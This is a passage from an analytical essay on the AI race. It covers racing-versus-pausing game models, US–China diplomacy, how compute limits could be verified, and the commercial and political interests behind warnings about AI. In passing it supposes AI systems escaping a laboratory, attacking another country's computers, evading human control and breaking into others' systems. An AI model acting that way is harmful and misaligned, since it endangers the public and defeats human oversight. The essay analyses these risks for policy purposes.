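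In this scenario the follower gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's methods. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the global risk falls to 29%. A leading country can therefore slow down for a while without anyone else's agreement. Donald Trump has estimated the American lead at about a year, which would allow even more time.

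The 29% figure generously assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes its project. That might happen if the first country to finish used its AI to contain the second's. If the second country's project instead stays dangerous until it is complete, slowing down reduces the risk far less. Even a joint pause of 24 months would then leave the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under the generous assumption.

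Some domestic rules could backfire. In one invented scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% if the other country is racing. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are strongest, which lets a less careful rival catch up. A rule that puts 25% of computing power into safety and 5% into capability research throughout does much better, with a global risk of 41%. The exact figures mean little because the scenario is invented, but they are a good reason to consider what a rival would do when judging any domestic limit on the pace of AI development.

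### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the original model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, to 1, where it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster.

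Suppose two teams know each other's ability. The leader can then maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were any more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

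Adding more teams can also increase the danger. So can information about rivals' progress, because teams that know they are nearly tied have more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for having companies publish how advanced their AI systems are. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, and an agreement would need some openness to work.

Gan's model allows for agreements. It gives two countries a choice between pausing and racing, with these illustrative payoffs:

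| | Country B pauses | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

In a model where two countries each choose whether to race or pause, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one races alone and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

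Countries A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race the same way, assuming that governments care more about being ahead of their rivals than about absolute safety.

The result changes if racing is more dangerous. If the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, and the other numbers don't change, racing alone is worth less than 2.5 once that risk passes 34%. Neither country then wants to break a pause that it expects the other to keep, though each would still race if it expected the other to. Above 70%, a country should pause even if its rival doesn't.

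*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites scholars who think the real race is a "trust dilemma" of this middle kind, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. When the risk is low, countries may gain nothing from an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players do better than two careful ones as long as no disaster happens. Mutual caution gives better results only when the maximum risk a player runs by being reckless exceeds about 13%.

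The dispute about the probability of extinction therefore affects diplomacy too. A president unconcerned about extinction will see a treaty as giving up an advantage for nothing, while one who puts the risk at 50% will see that both sides have good reason to stop. Even a very dangerous race could continue if the leaders involved thought it was safe.

### Whether China would agree

The investor George Soros wanted rules but doubted that anyone could enforce them. Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* summarises his argument that the rules would have to be "globally enforceable" because countries have such strong incentives to cheat. He considered such enforcement "unattainable" while open and closed societies are in conflict. Jaan Tallinn's moratorium faces the same difficulty if it must cover every country that can train frontier models.

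Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Sylvia Barmack reply in the same collection that democracies could play "economic hardball" by closing their markets to AI products that lack proper safeguards. They are mainly concerned with surveillance technology, and their method suits products that companies want to export. It would have much less effect on a model that a government kept for its own army or that a company used only for research.

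Trump thinks rivalry with China is a reason not to hold back. Constantin reports that he said in September that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win. In the payoff table, this corresponds to the United States getting 0.6 while the other country gets 3.2. That risk is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause that both sides could verify.

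Others believe China has its own reasons to agree. An AI that escaped human control would endanger Chinese citizens as much as American ones, and the Communist Party does not want to lose power to anyone, including a machine. A joint pause would also stop the leading country from pulling further ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that Trump opposed regulation but China did not, according to AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). But Clark's company is campaigning for regulation, so China's own statements and actions are better evidence.

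### What China said and did in 2026

China's leader, Xi Jinping, met Trump in Washington in September and publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", as Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for AI rules centred on the United Nations (UN) and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. In November China voted for a Russian resolution on AI at the UN.

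China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023, providers of many public generative AI services have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring of AI risks. But the registration rules are largely about controlling the content chatbots produce for the public. Neither those rules nor Xi's statement commits China to limiting how capable its models become.

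The open-source proposal could make a limit harder to enforce, because published models spread the abilities a treaty would try to contain. However, in his work on competing companies, Gan calculates that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, developers publish late and keep some of their research secret, so open release is a poor substitute for an agreement.

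### Where diplomacy stands

The European Commission called for global rules in September, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit. The two leaders agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Reports differ on whether they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) report that they did, whereas Mills reports only an agreement to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

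An incident channel between the United States and China would still be useful, though it wouldn't slow AI development in either country. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, China might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Without the two leading AI powers, the Paris Call can't do much about the race between them.

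Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Within days, a vote in a UN committee showed how hard that would be. The committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with the United States, Britain and the European Union's members opposed. Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту* lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters and reports 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, according to Kommersant's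 *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

The vote was on a draft that affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. It did not concern extinction, and the draft would not limit anyone's models. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. So the EU can want global rules and still vote against this text. Many developing countries are concerned instead about having no say. Mills notes that a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might reduce the danger and still exclude those countries.

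The United States has resisted even the UN's scientific work on AI. In February the General Assembly overwhelmingly approved a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects and risks, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Nations record shows that the American delegate stated a "strong objection" and asked for a recorded vote. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and could bring together governments that the Paris Call did not. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding.

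### What inspectors could count

An agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

Gan examines a plan proposed by the AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

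Large training runs are hard to hide. As calculated earlier for SB 53, one Nvidia H100 chip would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. The chips, servers and cooling would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies would notice the demand. A developer could spread the work over ten smaller sites, but each would still use as much power as a few thousand homes.

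It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a problem, which from outside looks much like answering customers' questions. Detailed records would help, but they could also reveal military and commercial secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. His own estimates leave out this security risk.

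Inspectors can't count ideas, and better algorithms weaken any limit on computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. To stay as strict, a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit at the same rate, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. A halt to large experiments would probably slow the discovery of new methods, but researchers could still test ideas on small models.

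### How long a pause could hold

With the payoffs in the table, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and starts racing again. Keeping the agreement gets it 2.5, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which won't reassure anyone who thinks the result could be extinction. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, over four times the most that either country would pay for in this example.

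"In time" means before the follower reaches the leader's level. During a pause both countries stop improving their models, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start | Can the agreement hold? |
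|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.0 times | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.4 times | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.7 times | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 2.1 times | No |

After month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could never begin. If both sides also had to do the same amount of safety research, it could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more to both.

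None of these dates comes close to the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes. But they rest on invented payoffs, and a treaty could change the most important assumption by limiting the production of new chips. Gan's calculation also leaves out new algorithms that researchers discover during the pause, which would further shorten the time to catch up.

A pause is harder to sustain when both sides have equal computing power. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. Export controls that keep China short of chips therefore make a pause safer for the United States in this model. They may also make China less willing to sign one, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

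Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement to pause. If a race between two countries is far more dangerous than one country going ahead alone, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused. The rival knows this, so the threat to resume racing doesn't deter it from cheating. With the risks in Gan's 18-month scenario, an agreement is possible only from about month 6 to month 10, after safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

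### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent because its inspections didn't have to be perfect. In 1989, an American government assessment of the planned START treaty, which would limit long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered and having time to respond. Inspectors of AI data centres could work to the same standard, missing some hidden chips as long as they found a dangerous project in time to respond.

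The comparison is weaker on how large a violation must be to matter. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If Russia had secretly deployed 50 more, the United States could still have destroyed Russia in retaliation, so Russia would have gained almost nothing. But a small hidden AI project might gain a great deal if it used each model to build a better one.

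How hard it would be to enforce an international pause depends on whether a temporary lead is enough to win. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which fails to respond. The leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because it has much more computing power when it resumes work. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating and the agreement is fairly easy to keep. If a lead of a few months would let a country disable its rival's data centres, inspectors would have to catch far smaller violations than any nuclear treaty has required.

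## Whose interests the warnings and the objections serve

A lead in AI gives a country power and earns a company money. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its rivals and a law makes everyone work at half speed. The rivals then need six months to reach the point Anthropic is at now, and Anthropic sells the best model for longer. So it is reasonable to suspect that Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown serves his company. It is reasonable to suspect opponents of regulation of self-interest too, because many of them own parts of companies that new rules would slow down.

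### Rules that suit the companies they bind

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that such rules tend to attract two kinds of supporter. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who had the Sunday trade to themselves. In his June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen compared the heads of AI companies who ask for regulation to the bootleggers.

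Bootleggers profited from the limits on alcohol that Baptists supported. The Baptists could still have been right about drink, but such profits are a reason to check whom the details of a law favour. The state laws that Anthropic supported would do little to keep out newcomers, since they exempt small developers from most duties. Anthropic has also asked for a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect itself more than most rivals. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would do more to protect established companies, as would strict rules on open-weight models, which compete with paid ones.

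Of the proposals, the slowdown most obviously benefits the leading company. Yet Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it on the day it appeared, though both were behind. Self-interest could explain their support too, because companies that are behind want time to catch up. If self-interest can explain support from both leaders and followers, we can infer little about anyone's motives from who supports the slowdown.

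Karpf thinks Amodei believes his own warnings but puts his commercial ambitions first, because he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf's most useful criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for a job at the company they were examining, and those paid the same would probably depend on funding from people with money in Anthropic.

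Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. But American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, and Andersen still approved its accounts while earning about $52 million in fees from Enron in 2000. The example therefore supports a slightly different conclusion, that a legal requirement isn't enough if the company chooses and pays its own examiner. Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June proposal to let the government block models.

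### Danger as advertising

Critics also call talk of extinction a sales pitch, because it implies that AI is powerful enough to be useful at work. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

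Sellers of dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco companies did for decades. A bank choosing an AI agent wants one that is capable and obedient, so news that a company's models have broken into other people's systems should deter it. Evan Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence, was even worse publicity. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation that prompted them.

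The accusation is stronger when the audience is investors. Recursive self-improvement could be enormously profitable for much the same reason that it is frightening. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the warnings of September did not frighten investors away. It is much less clear whether the warnings attracted any, because Anthropic had also had two profitable quarters.

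### The statement on the eve of the share offering

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the nonprofit's 2023 sentence on extinction. The new statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

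The statement's signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to cause extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both could sign because the statement criticises one company's conduct without estimating the danger or proposing a law. Some signatories have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Verdon runs a hardware company. But most of the published names are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious stake in a competitor.

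Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more detailed charges, including that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and that in February it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its responsible scaling policy, which sets out its safety rules. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson still defended the company by citing the policy as setting out when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The charge about the policy weakens that defence, because a promise to pause is worth much less if it depends on what rivals do.

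The organisers also say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Amodei gave his own account in a long post on 7 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said the big companies hated California's SB 1047, and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral. So he sketched several alternative versions of the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the weakened bill anyway.

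Anthropic's request for lighter rules is hard to reconcile with a wish to burden its rivals. The company may simply have wanted lighter rules for itself, but Amodei's account of the next two years suggests otherwise. He says Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law.

### The leaked bill

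Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The draft bill that Politico published in October would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim explains that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

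The federal rules replacing those laws were not rigorous. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but critics quoted by Hashim noted that the rules did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

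Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that lawmakers treat such a draft as a statement of what a company wants.

Amodei went further than Cimino in a December post. He accepted that the language on state laws was too broad and that his team had exceeded its task, and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that Anthropic's position had not changed, and that he would have read every word twice in a serious attempt to pass a law.

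That may well be how the draft came about, but it is a poor defence of the contents. Careless wording on state laws doesn't explain why evaluators could certify themselves or why the government would find it so hard to win in court. The draft would have protected Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic, so it looks more like regulatory capture on behalf of the whole industry than a barrier to competition. Hashim traces this to fear of an unpredictable government, and Anthropic had some reason to be afraid after the June order that shut down two of its models.

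### The reply that there is no plot

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the stories that the warnings are a corporate plot are clearly false. He points out that researchers outside the leading companies are just as worried, as surveys of mostly academic researchers suggest. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon probably gave up millions.

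This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear to make money. But the worried researchers are less independent of the industry, and of one another, than Alexander suggests. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world", and agreement among people who share colleagues and reading lists is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Many sceptics also pass Alexander's test. The superforecasters who put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, for example, had no AI company to protect.

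Alexander also shows that Amodei's fears are older than his company. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race and hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate. Altman said in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

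So owning shares in AI companies did not lead these men to believe in the danger. They more likely started AI companies because they already expected AI to be so powerful. Their early statements are much weaker evidence that their shares don't influence which measures they favour now. Someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares may sincerely fear extinction and still find it easier to believe in a 14-day wait between models than in a halt.

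Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have been risky for the companies, since they helped inspire a bill under which developers could go to prison for 20 years. But companies sometimes follow bad plans, so this risk is weaker evidence against a plot than what Amodei said in 2013.

### Investors who oppose regulation

Andreessen's firm has invested in many AI companies, Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, and Andrew Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the extinction argument, runs a company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. All of them could lose money if regulation slowed the industry.

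Such an interest can justify a lot of political spending. Suppose an investor holds $10 billion in AI companies, and a proposed law would reduce the value of those holdings by 5%, or $500 million. Spending $50 million against the law would pay off if it raised the chance of defeating it by more than ten percentage points. The investor could make this calculation without having any view about extinction.

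Investors' interest in the outcome doesn't make their arguments wrong. EconoTimes reports that the investor David Sacks has said safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers. This is true of some rules, such as compulsory approval before release.

A company that calls its own product dangerous risks losing customers, while an investor who calls the same product safe is making a claim that investors usually make. The company's statement is therefore better evidence about the danger, but both have an obvious reason to prefer whichever law suits them.

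### Money in the 2026 midterms

The two sides also fought through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal filings that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

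| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

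Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. This condition has limited force because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on other work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. OpenAI's position is also awkward, because the company backs mandatory national safety requirements while its president helps fund the campaign for light regulation.

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the figures in the table imply. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had little basis for calling the result a victory for light regulation.

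In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the side it backed had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

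The midterm results are weak evidence of what voters think about extinction risk. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres. The results do suggest that money alone can't buy AI policy, at least when the public is paying attention. Donors may still have gained access to the winners of safe seats, and election results can't measure that access.

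### An investor who wants the training to stop

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He now wants a moratorium on the training that made the company valuable. In a 2023 interview with Semafor, he said he had invested in AI companies partly to gain a voice on safety, and that the strategy had failed. He praised Anthropic for taking safety more seriously than its competitors, but wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

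The leaders of AI companies make a related argument that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) asks whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, and whether earning billions changes the answer. He isn't certain, but he insists that people who take on this responsibility must do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

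Soares was criticising company leaders, but an investor has to answer the same question. Tallinn can reply that he helped found the institute behind the 2023 pause letter and is publicly calling for a halt. It is harder for him to answer the objection that his money helped create another competitor, which can make a race more dangerous. His best defence is that someone less concerned about safety would have invested the same amount. That would be easy to believe of an investment in Anthropic in 2026, but it is less certain for 2021, when the company was new.

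Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, would probably lose a great deal of money if governments imposed the moratorium he asks for. The company's existing models would stay in use and face no better rivals, but investors were paying for growth. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell them about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, which today's models could hardly earn.

### How far to discount an interested witness

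People's interests affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company head would warn of extinction with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Someone who put the risk at 10% should raise that estimate only to about 14% on hearing the warning. Now suppose researchers are five times as likely to resign and give up a fortune if the danger is real. One such resignation should raise the same 10% to about 36%. A second resignation would add less if both people had relied on the same evidence.

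The strength of an argument doesn't depend on trust in the person making it. The claim that nobody can safely test a system strong enough to take over has the same merit whether it comes from Amodei or from a mathematician with no shares in AI companies. Ng's role running an AI fund doesn't weaken his point that the maker of an electric motor can't know how people will use it.

But many of the facts these arguments rely on come from the companies themselves. Outsiders learned how much computing Anthropic's models used, for example, only because Anthropic told them. Independent checks of each company's claims would be much better than guessing how much to discount them.
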